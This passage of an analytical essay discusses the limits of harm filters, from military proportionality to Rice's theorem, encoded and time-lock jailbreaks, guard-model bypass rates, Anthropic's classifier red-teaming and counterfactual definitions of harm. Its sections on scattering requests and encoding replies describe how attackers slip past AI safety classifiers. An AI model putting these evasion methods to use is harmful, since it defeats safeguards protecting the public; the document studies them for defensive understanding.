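| Acceptable deaths | Deaths counted | Result |
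|---|---|---|
| 3, for one strike's share of the advantage | 8, from one strike | Each strike fails |
| 30, for the whole network | 8, from one strike | Each strike passes, and 80 people die |
| 30, for the whole network | 80, from all ten strikes | The operation fails |

In the middle row, every strike falls within the limit of 30 deaths per strike, but the total is far above what the commander would accept for the operation. This happens because the commander has counted the same advantage ten times.

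When harm and advantage cover the same span, adding strikes together doesn't cause this problem by itself. If each strike's harm is within the limit justified by its own advantage, the total harm is within the sum of those limits. The committee's argument that lawful attacks don't add up to a crime is therefore sound if the advantages add up too. They may not, because a second strike on a headquarters that the first has already disabled gains little, even if a planner values both equally.

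Judging each strike by its own advantage can also block acceptable operations. An enemy might be able to reroute its messages until it has lost nearly every relay station, so the first few strikes would achieve almost nothing on their own. If the ten strikes would kill only one civilian each, the operation would stay well within the commander's limit of 30, but the first strikes would fail a test that ignored the others.

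### The television station in Belgrade

The prosecutor's committee had to decide how many strikes to judge together when it considered NATO's attack on a Serbian television station on April 23, 1999. The attack killed between 10 and 17 people, and broadcasts reportedly resumed within hours. The committee assumed for the sake of argument that the station was a lawful target.

Judged by itself, the strike apparently gained little. But the committee wrote that proportionality shouldn't necessarily depend on one incident alone, citing its reading of the Kupreškić paragraph as calling for an overall assessment. It treated the strike as part of a coordinated attack on Yugoslavia's military command network, which also included radio towers and power supplies. It recommended against an investigation.

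So the committee considered all the attacks on the network when it explained the military advantage, but in discussing the strike it didn't add up the civilians those attacks killed. Elsewhere it considered the total for the campaign, about 500 civilian deaths, and concluded that this figure didn't suggest a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. Whether the total was excessive for what NATO gained is a separate question.

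The committee relied mainly on public documents. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied only in general terms, so the committee couldn't check what planners had expected from each strike.

The casualty figures provide some support for judging strikes one by one. NATO aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties. Human Rights Watch, which the committee relied on, documented 90 incidents with civilian deaths, and 12 of them accounted for nearly two thirds of the dead. Most of the deaths therefore came from a few disasters rather than from thousands of small, accepted losses. In several of the worst incidents, NATO said its forces had not known they were hitting civilians. In one, pilots mistook a refugee convoy for a military one and killed about 70 to 75 people. A filter that judged one strike at a time could have stopped that attack if it had received correct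 information about the vehicles.

### Deaths that come later

Some of the harm from a military strike happens after the explosion. A strike on a power station may kill a few workers, but the loss of electricity can stop water pumps and sewage treatment and leave hospitals without power. People may then die of infections, or because a hospital can't treat them. Lawyers call such consequences *reverberating effects*.

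The governor's calculation can't include these deaths because it counts only the damage within a weapon's blast radius. The governor's rule against damaging hospitals doesn't prevent them if the hospital is across town from the power station.

The best-known example is Iraq in 1991, where a coalition led by the United States bombed power stations, oil refineries, bridges and other targets. Daponte's *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* estimated how many people would have died in Iraq that year without the war, then grouped the excess deaths by cause: the war itself, the violence that followed, and the health effects of damaged infrastructure. It attributed about 3,500 civilian deaths to the war's direct effects and about 111,000 deaths to the later health effects, roughly 30 times as many.

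The second figure is much less certain than the first, because it depends on an estimate of normal mortality. Iraq had about 18 million people, so an error of one death per thousand in the normal annual rate would change the total by 18,000. Trade sanctions had also been in force since August 1990, and uprisings after the war disrupted services further, so the effects of the bombing are hard to isolate.

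For a household survey published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992, interviewers asked mothers about their children's births and deaths, and researchers compared death rates before and after the war began. They estimated about 46,900 extra deaths of children under five between January and August 1991. This total covers a different period and only young children, so it doesn't directly contradict Daponte's. Surveys done after 2003 found no large, lasting rise in child mortality during the 1990s. That casts doubt on the highest estimates for the decade, though a brief rise in 1991 could disappear in averages over several years.

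Even the lowest of these estimates is far above the number of civilians killed directly. But none of the methods shows how many deaths each strike caused, which a commander reviewing a strike on one power station would need to know.

### When the order of strikes matters

Damage to a power grid can grow faster than the number of strikes. Suppose a city has four power stations and needs any two to keep its water plant and hospitals running. Each strike will probably kill one worker, and the military value of each station justifies up to ten deaths.

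| Strike | Immediate deaths | Later deaths, given the stations already lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 60 |
| Fourth | 1 | 140 |

A filter that counts only immediate deaths allows all four strikes, for an expected total of 204 deaths. A filter that predicts power cuts, but evaluates each strike as if the other three stations still worked, also allows all four. A filter with up-to-date information about the grid allows the first two strikes and blocks the third.

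In this example, judging one strike at a time works well enough if the filter accounts for damage from earlier strikes. It fails again if planners approve all four strikes for the same night and assess each against an undamaged grid. In that case, they need to share their plans before anyone approves the third strike.

### How far ahead a commander must look

According to *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017), there is growing agreement that the law requires commanders to consider reverberating effects they can reasonably foresee, but the exact scope of the duty is unsettled. The ICRC holds that foreseeable effects count. The main objection is practical, because whether people die months later may depend on how quickly the enemy repairs the damage, whether sanctions keep out spare parts, and what the civilians do. Some lawyers would therefore limit the assessment to the days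 or weeks after the strike.

Other lawyers reply that the protocol requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but places no such limit on the harm. On this reading, a commander who expects deaths months later must count them. Gisel reports that several experts at the 2016 meeting held this view, while one would have counted only harm that the attack causes in a single step.

The experts considered a case in which a power station supplies both an enemy command post and a city. They generally agreed that the effects on hospitals and drinking water count. They disagreed about heating, which some considered relevant where people might freeze. One expert would have excluded the loss of air conditioning, even in a very hot country. Another described a hospital with a week's fuel for its generators and no certainty of getting more. That expert thought the harm counted but wondered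 how anyone could quantify it.

Some harms are too remote from an attack for the commander to have to count them. One expert imagined an attack on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz that raises the world price of oil. The higher price forces a distant government to cut bread subsidies, and some of the country's poorest people die of malnutrition. The expert thought the commander would not have to count those deaths.

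Experience makes more effects foreseeable. After 1991, armies could no longer claim that the consequences of destroying a country's power supply were speculative. In the 2003 war, the coalition attacked switching stations instead of power stations because switching stations are easier to repair. One expert thought the coalition may have done this as a matter of policy, not because it believed the law required it.

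Françoise Hampson, a British legal scholar whom the ICTY prosecutor's committee quoted, had suggested changing the definition of a military target instead, if the evidence from Iraq showed a need. The definition could require planners to consider the likely cumulative effect on civilians of attacking targets of that kind. A planner would then have to think about power stations as a group before approving a strike on the first one.

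### Why commanders still judge each strike

A commander can usually estimate who will be near a target at the time of a strike. Estimating the effect of a whole campaign requires information about other units' plans, future repairs and the enemy's response, and a junior officer under fire doesn't have much of it. Some experts at the 2016 meeting warned that rules requiring too much prediction would be unworkable.

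Reviewing each strike separately also makes it clear who is responsible. If a strike is plainly excessive, an investigator can ask who approved it and what that person knew. Arkin's design preserves this accountability by requiring somebody to accept responsibility before the weapon may fire. But if a hundred officers each approve an acceptable strike and the total harm is excessive, nobody is clearly responsible for the total unless a senior commander had a duty to monitor it.

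A wider view might even weaken the protection of civilians. Some experts warned that if each attack is measured against the benefit of winning the war, almost any harm will seem acceptable. A planner could also excuse a terrible strike on the grounds that the campaign had killed few people so far, an excuse that reviewing each strike separately rules out.

These are good reasons to keep checking each strike, but they don't rule out a second check. A headquarters that directs a campaign knows far more than a pilot does, and can regularly compare the total harm with the results. If the harm is too great for the results, it could lower the limit for each strike or stop attacking a certain kind of target, while commanders continue to judge individual attacks.

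### Counting cumulative harm

Several researchers are now trying to turn such a check into law or policy. The University of Oxford describes a £1.5 million project, led by the University of Essex, on "cumulative civilian harm", which covers deaths across many attacks and the indirect effects of long wars, such as collapsing infrastructure. Georgetown Law, which is also involved, argues that existing rules govern single attacks and the decision to go to war but don't adequately require decision-makers to consider how harm builds up over the course of a war. The concept is still in development, according to a Just Security article that applies it to Gaza and whose author sits on the project's advisory board.

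One proposal would add a rule of "strategic proportionality" to the law, requiring states to keep assessing their use of force throughout a conflict.

In an article on cumulative mental harm, Diamond and van Benthem look instead to existing duties: the general protection of civilians, proportionality and the obligation to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. They argue that the parties to a conflict must set up a framework for putting these protections into practice. The duty of constant care is a natural basis for a cumulative check because it applies to military operations as a whole, so a commander doesn't first have to decide where one attack ends and the next begins.

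A running total would still be harder to use than the privacy budget of a statistical database. A database operator can calculate how much of the budget each answer uses, but an army often doesn't know how many people its last strike killed, let alone how many will die later because of it. The acceptable total also depends on how much the campaign is achieving, which its commanders have an interest in overstating. If the limit were a fixed number, an enemy that learned it could place civilians near military targets so that strikes would use it up.

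## The argument that judging harmful meaning is undecidable

In most of the cases so far, a filter failed because it lacked a fact, such as who controlled an account or what was in a cup. Some computer scientists argue that a filter can fail even when it has all the relevant text, because no algorithm can work out in general what a program or a message will do. Their argument starts from a theorem the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

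### Rice's theorem

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every case. "Does this program contain the word 'delete'?" is decidable, because an algorithm can search the program's text. "Does this program ever delete the user's files?" is about the program's behaviour. Rice proved that questions about what programs compute are undecidable unless the answer is the same for every program.

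The proof relies on the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. For the question about deleting files, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a perfect filter exists, which decides for every program whether it ever deletes the user's files.
2. Take any program P and seal it off, so that it can compute but can't touch any files. Then write a new program, Q, which first runs P and afterwards deletes the user's files.
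3. If P stops, Q goes on to delete the files. If P runs forever, Q never reaches that step. So Q is harmful exactly when P stops.
4. The filter's verdict on Q therefore reveals whether P stops. Since P could be any program, the filter solves the halting problem, which is impossible. So the perfect filter can't exist.

A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody has found an odd perfect number. Suppose, for example, that P tests the odd numbers one after another and stops when it finds a perfect one. Then a filter that judges Q correctly also settles whether an odd perfect number exists.

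The theorem shows that no single procedure can judge every program correctly. It doesn't rule out judging a particular program. Q is either harmful or harmless, and a mathematician may one day prove which.

Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, similarly showed in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1987) that no virus detector can be perfect. He imagined a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector finds it clean. If the detector flags the program as a virus, it is wrong because the program then does nothing, and if it finds the program clean, it is wrong because the program then spreads.

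### From programs to language models

In the 2023 paper that introduced mosaic prompts, Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to language models. They distinguish *semantic* censorship, which judges whether a text's meaning is harmful, from *syntactic* censorship, which only checks the text for a pattern such as a banned word. A provider may want to block malicious programs that a language model writes. If the provider defines "malicious" by what a program does, Rice's theorem implies that no filter can classify every program correctly.

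The same problem affects prompts. A prompt can contain instructions that amount to a program, and sometimes the only way to learn what they produce is to run the model.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, because real inputs, outputs and memory are finite. The theorem also covers less than the word "semantic" suggests, because it is about programs, and an explanation of how to make a poison isn't a program. Whether the explanation is harmful depends on whether the chemistry is right and on who reads it, and the theorem doesn't address either.

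### If any message could be in code

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem is meant to hold for outputs of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its output in any code that the user describes.
- A harmful output is just as harmful in code if the recipient can decode it.
- The filter reads only the output and has no information about which codes the user can decode.

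Under these assumptions, the provider has to permit either every output or none.

Suppose a model can give only four replies. The provider permits "It will rain" and "It will be sunny", and forbids "The safe opens with 4196" and "The safe opens with 7302". A user could have a code book in which rain stands for 4196 and sun for 7302. The filter can't determine whether "It will rain" is a forbidden message in code. Since the user may be able to decode it, the second assumption makes the reply impermissible. The same reasoning applies to "It will be sunny", so no reply is permitted.

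The general proof works the same way. If at least one output is permitted and at least one is forbidden, some encoding turns the forbidden output into the permitted one, so the permitted one wasn't permissible. The provider can avoid this contradiction only by forbidding nothing or everything.

The first assumption is reasonable. Glukhov and colleagues noted that 2023 models made mistakes when following such instructions, but that a model with a code interpreter could apply an encoding exactly.

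The second assumption is much more doubtful as the proof uses it. It is sensible to treat a coded recipe as a recipe if the recipient has the key. But the proof counts an output as harmful whenever some recipient *might* have a suitable key, even if the model encoded nothing. By this standard even "Good morning" is harmful, because with the right code book it can stand for anything. A provider would want to know how likely a reply is to carry a hidden message, and the proof doesn't take that likelihood into account.

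How much of the secret the code book already contains also matters. In the example, the user knew that the combination was one of two numbers and learned which. If the code book had 10,000 harmless sentences, one for each four-digit number, a single reply could reveal a combination the user had no idea of. But a code book that turned "It will rain" into ten pages of instructions would have to contain those ten pages, so its owner would not need the model.

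A general-purpose cipher avoids this difficulty because it works on text the user has never read. But its output usually looks like gibberish, and a provider could refuse gibberish without inconveniencing many people. Glukhov and colleagues answer that a code can also make its output pass whatever test of form the provider chooses. They point out that even if only two different replies are permitted, a sequence of them can carry any text, at one bit per reply. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 replies.

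The third assumption limits the theorem most. The user has to tell the model in the conversation which code to use. A filter that reads only the reply receives the same text whether the user asked for a forecast or for a combination in code, so it must judge both replies the same way. If the filter also reads the prompt, the text it receives differs between the two cases. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their second theorem doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt and reply together. Such a filter still has to judge programs, and a user can still split a request across conversations.

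### A filter with less computing power than the model

Rice's theorem applies to any algorithm, however slow. In practice, providers want a fast filter, because one that used as much computing as the model would add delay and cost to every reply. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue that using less computing for the filter than for the model creates a weakness that no amount of training can remove.

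Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts, and it depends on several assumptions. The filter must run much faster than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), this means that if the model takes *t* steps, the filter takes *t*^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε = ½ and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter takes a million. The filter may learn from the model's behaviour during training, but it can't look inside the model when it judges a prompt. Innocent prompts must also vary greatly, and the filter must accept nearly all of them, since otherwise it could refuse everything.

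The remaining assumptions come from cryptography. A *time-lock puzzle* is a sealed message that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open, even with many computers working in parallel. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers have good candidates for both but no proof that either exists.

Given all this, there is a model for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that no fast filter can tell from innocent ones. In outline, the attacker hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which only the model has enough time to solve, and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt.

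This argument works only if the filter has less computing power than the model. The two prompts differ, unlike the two situations in the same-state argument, so a filter with as much time as the model could open the puzzle and read the request. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that don't need this gap, but in those the model helps the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

### How far the result reaches

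The theorem establishes only that some models can't be protected this way. The model in the proof is specially built to look for puzzles in its prompts and follow any instructions it finds in them, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour is contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the proof when it concludes that every such filter, present or future, can be bypassed.

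Ball and colleagues give two answers. First, an outside body such as a regulator might impose a filter without being able to inspect the models behind it, so the filter would have to work for all of them, including badly made or malicious ones. Second, weaknesses that look artificial have turned out to matter in practice. People had regarded one flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity before a thief used it to take more than $60 million in 2016.

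*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the revised version of the paper, adds a small experiment. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, the guard model Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma let through 79%. With the prompts written in simple codes, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%, depending on the code. This shows that small guard models are easy to evade, but it doesn't test the theorem, because simple codes are nothing like time-lock puzzles. A filter could learn to decode simple codes or to refuse any prompt that contains one.

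A second theorem covers filters that read the prompt and the reply together, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies only to harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure, because measuring it takes far longer than either of them runs. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in a reply. Unlike Glukhov and colleagues' code, the disguise needs no shared secret, because the recipient can uncover the contents by spending enough time.

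### Whether judgement needs intelligence

The 2025 paper draws a philosophical conclusion from these theorems, that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". The argument is a dilemma. If the filter is much weaker than the model, some harmful prompts get past it. If the filter is as strong as the model, the provider might as well use the filter instead of the untrusted model. Somebody would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

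Ball and colleagues direct this partly at a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others to use a "Scientist AI" as a guard for AI agents. The Scientist AI would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio's group accepts that a guard has to be as intelligent as the system it checks. Ball and colleagues ask why, in that case, anyone would still run the system being checked.

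A guard trained differently from the model could be worth having even if the two are the same size, because one may catch a mistake the other misses. A company may require two signatures on a large payment for the same reason, even though either manager could approve it alone. The theorems also measure running time, not intelligence. A guard may need a lot of time to unpack a prompt and still be unable to do what the prompt asks.

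The revised version drops the phrase about intelligence and judgement from its title and abstract. It concludes that filtering requires about as much computation as the model uses and access to the model's internals, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. These conclusions still go beyond the theorem. A filter that is much faster than the model will fail for some models, but it doesn't follow that every real model needs a filter of its own size, or that a filter of that size would be enough.

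The condition about internals is the more useful part. The theorem's filter has to solve the puzzle itself because it has no access to the model's internal computations. A filter with that access could reuse work the model has already done, with very little extra computation.

### Filters that are safe but imperfect

Rice's theorem rules out a filter that never errs, but a filter can catch every harmful program if it may also refuse some harmless ones. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring every program to eventually stop. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it obeys this rule, but a checker can accept only programs that stop within 100 steps. Every program it accepts obeys the rule, but it wrongly refuses those that would have stopped later. Java's checks on a program before it runs also accept or reject it in finite time.

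The theorem implies that a checker that never misses a harmful program must block infinitely many harmless ones. If it blocked only finitely many, its designer could list them as exceptions and get a perfect filter, which the theorem rules out. The loss is small if the blocked programs are mostly strange constructions like Q that nobody wants to run, but the filter is worthless if they include half of the software that people use.

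Real computers are finite, but this helps less than it seems to. A program with 300 bits of memory and no outside input can be in at most 2³⁰⁰ different states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such programs, but this method would take longer than the age of the universe. When memory is limited, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, which is why Ball and colleagues' approach is closer to practice than Rice's.

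Both results also concern the worst case. They prove that some inputs defeat the filter, but they don't show how often those inputs occur. Companies built useful virus scanners despite Cohen's proof, because the proof relies on a virus that runs the scanner on itself and does the opposite of what the scanner predicts, and most viruses don't do this.

Attackers can deliberately look for the hard cases, but disguising a request makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic measured this with two attacks that scatter a request through other text and obscure the reply. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks. Guessing would score about 25%. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore receive instructions that don't work. However,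 one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, and a better disguise might reduce it even less.

### Stopping an act without predicting it

The strongest reply to the argument from undecidability is that a filter often doesn't need to predict anything. Suppose a computer's owner wants no program ever to write to the boot sector, the part of the disk that starts the machine. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will do so is as hard as the halting problem. But a monitor can enforce the rule by checking each write when the program attempts it, much as Schneider's security automaton halts a program that tries to send after reading a file. Hamlen and colleagues use the boot-sector example to distinguish what an algorithm can decide from what a monitor can enforce.

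The same approach works for Q. A monitor can let Q search for an odd perfect number for as long as the owner likes, and block the deletion if the search succeeds. The monitor makes no false blocks and no misses, without having to determine whether such a number exists.

Some rules are enforceable even though no monitor could detect a violation. In another of Hamlen and colleagues' examples, administrators want to keep a file's existence secret, so a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. Like noninterference, that rule compares different runs, so a monitor watching one run can't check it. But the administrators can alter every program so that its directory listing leaves the file out. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. This enforces the rule without the administrators finding out which programs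 would have broken it.

A monitor also has limits, because it must recognise the forbidden act and intervene early enough. Recognising a write to the boot sector is easy, but recognising a malicious change to a file that the program is allowed to edit is hard. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate the timing problem with a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service should accept the signal only if the program will never use the resource again, which no algorithm can decide. If the service waits to see whether the program uses the resource again, it may already have lent the resource to another program by then.

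A language model's reply resembles that resource because the provider can withhold it but can't take it back once the user has read it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* refines Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A coding agent's dangerous action is often a command that the monitor can still block, but when a reply explains something, the last action the provider controls is usually releasing the text.

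### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Testers found two ways to get past Anthropic's older classifiers for weapons-related requests, which checked prompts and replies separately. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request so that the prompt classifier didn't recognise it, or have the model answer in terms that meant little to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. The second method is a working version of Glukhov and colleagues' code book. It succeeded because the filter judged the reply alone, which is the reason their theorem gives.

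The newer classifiers therefore check the prompt and then, as the model generates its reply, check each part of the reply together with the prompt. They can stop the reply partway through, so they act as a monitor on text the provider still controls.

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack several versions. A version had a "high-risk vulnerability" if a single attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The last column of the table shows the share of real traffic that each version refused or would have refused.

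| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, cheap then expensive | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and reply together seems to have roughly halved the rate of serious failures, and it also lowered refusals. But the counts are small. Testers found one vulnerability in the final version, and at the two-stage version's rate they would have found about 1.7 in the same number of attempts, so the difference is hardly evidence of an improvement. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

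In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single method that got the final version to answer all eight questions at that quality. Testers in the paid programme had found no such method for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

In the final version, the light classifier that screens all traffic is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model produces internally as it writes. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic. In an example with open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion a small separate classifier needs. The probe is much weaker than the model it guards, but Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover it, because it uses the model's internal numbers. When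 the researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, it did almost as well as the separate classifier. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background. The rate includes justified refusals, so at most 500 in a million requests would have been wrongly blocked. But it is an average across all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry or biology. On harmless scientific questions, the probe alone raised more alarms than the separate classifiers did, so researchers in those fields are probably wrongly blocked much more often than average.

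## Outputs whose harm depends on how they are used

Suppose someone gives a language model a program's code and asks it to find security flaws. A maintainer of the program would fix the flaws, while an intruder would use them to break into computers that run it. The model's answer can be identical in both cases. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", as an example of one that could serve either purpose.

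The obstacle here is missing information about what the person will do with the answer, rather than undecidability. Even a filter that analysed the answer perfectly would lack that information.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise this point in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), where they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all, including honest marketing.

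The same applies to disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false posts did.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the outputs. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. These defences can also check the link, which gives them information the model lacks.

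The argument is weaker for outputs that are dangerous almost regardless of who uses them. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt sexual images of children. They had also exempted intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. Blocking those images therefore means refusing all intimate images, and many developers accept losing the consensual ones. By the same reasoning, a provider could refuse detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, because few people need them for a good purpose. A filter that lacks context can still be useful, but it will block some legitimate requests, and the provider has to decide whether the protection justifies that.

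Cullen (2024) replies along these lines in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with this less than the two titles suggest, since they also think it is useful to train models to refuse some requests.

Downstream defenders may also be too slow. Email scanners have had a couple of decades to improve, but a new software flaw needs its own fix, which every user then has to install. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) claims that attackers are moving faster than many security teams can respond. OpenAI is promoting its own security products there, but the problem is real. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited an analysis that found little added risk from open models that search for flaws automatically. By August 2026 OpenAI was reporting that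 one of its models had found more than 400 serious flaws in the core of a single operating system, each of which somebody has to check and repair.

A provider can also notice patterns that a downstream defender can't, such as one account asking for hundreds of suspicious pieces of code. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and count this monitoring as a defence outside the model. They add that investigators reviewing an account may be able to use a past attack as evidence of the account's purpose. But that evidence comes too late to prevent the attack, and a service can't always tell who combines the answers it gives to separate accounts.

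### Harm as a comparison

To judge the flaw report, a filter would need some account of what happens after its release and what would have happened if it had not been released. Both are needed because, under the usual philosophical definition, an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this definition into a formula. They compare the result of an action with the result of some *default action*, such as giving a patient no treatment. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

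Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while Treatment 2 does this to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients. Survival statistics alone don't reveal this difference, so we need a *causal model*, which describes how actions lead to outcomes and therefore what would have happened to the same patient under another choice.

For the flaw report, suppose the default is refusal and there are two possible outcomes. Either the program's users stay safe, which is worth 1, or someone breaks into their computers, which is worth 0.

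- If the model refuses, there is a 20% chance that some other intruder finds the flaw and breaks in.
- If it answers a maintainer, the maintainer fixes the flaw and the users stay safe.
- If it answers an intruder, the intruder breaks in.

Let *m* be the probability that the person asking is an intruder, and assume that whether they are one is independent of whether anyone else would find the flaw. Answering does harm if the person asking breaks in and the users would have been safe after a refusal, which has probability 0.8 × *m*. Answering does good if someone else would have broken in but a maintainer fixes the flaw first, which has probability 0.2 × (1 − *m*).

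| Chance that an intruder is asking | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.19 | +0.15 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

The answer is identical in every row, but blocking it becomes the better decision once *m* passes 20%. A filter that reads only the text can at best use the average *m* for everyone who sends such a request.

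Richens and colleagues also let a decision-maker give harm more weight than benefit, as doctors often do. If a provider counts harm five times as heavily, it should refuse even at 5%, because the weighted harm (5 × 0.04 = 0.20) is slightly more than the benefit (0.19).

### The choice of default

Under this formula, the default action never counts as harmful, because the formula compares it with itself. If refusal is the default, refusing to help a maintainer counts as harmless, even if someone later exploits the flaw the maintainer would have fixed.

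Now suppose the default is to answer, perhaps because maintainers have come to rely on the tool. At *m* = 5%, answering does no harm by definition, and refusing has an expected harm of 0.19. The provider that counts harm five times as heavily should now answer, even though the probabilities haven't changed. The default makes no difference to a provider that weighs harm and benefit equally, because it compares a 95% chance that users stay safe with an 80% chance in either case.

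In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to using a default action at all. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but if the default is to follow clinical guidelines and the doctor followed them, the formula gives a harm of zero.

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and another available action would have left them better off. Somebody still has to choose the level. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the level. They regard this flexibility as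 an advantage because it makes clear what people disagree about.

Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on what other actions were available. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, swerving caused the lesser injury. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided both the fence and the worse crash. Similarly, a filter that can only allow or block a report of a software flaw can't send it privately to the program's maintainer.

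These choices can change the numbers greatly. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) returns to the two treatments and compares them with each other as well as with no treatment. Treatment 1 now harms 16% of patients instead of none, because 20% die and Treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of them. Treatment 2 harms 20%, because the count includes patients it kills who would have died of the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues reply that their critics' definition attributes harm to some harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

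### Deciding by who asks

A provider can change *m* by choosing whom to answer, even though *m* is not a property of the text itself. Suppose 800 maintainers and 200 intruders ask for flaw reports, so that *m* is 20% and answering everyone does as much harm as good. An identity check that admits 80% of the maintainers and 10% of the intruders lets in 640 maintainers and 20 intruders, which lowers *m* to 3% among those admitted. Among those rejected, *m* is 53%, which justifies refusing them as a group, but that group includes 160 maintainers who are falsely blocked.

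OpenAI began a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused requests from many security professionals. In August OpenAI expanded the programme, now called Daybreak, and divided it into two tiers, described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

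*Daybreak Blue* is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. It removes the filters around OpenAI's general-purpose models, though the models themselves still refuse some requests. *Daybreak Red* provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, for work such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires legal attestations, restricts what approved users may do and monitors their use. When the programme began, OpenAI prohibited even verified users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

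OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or gain extra privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

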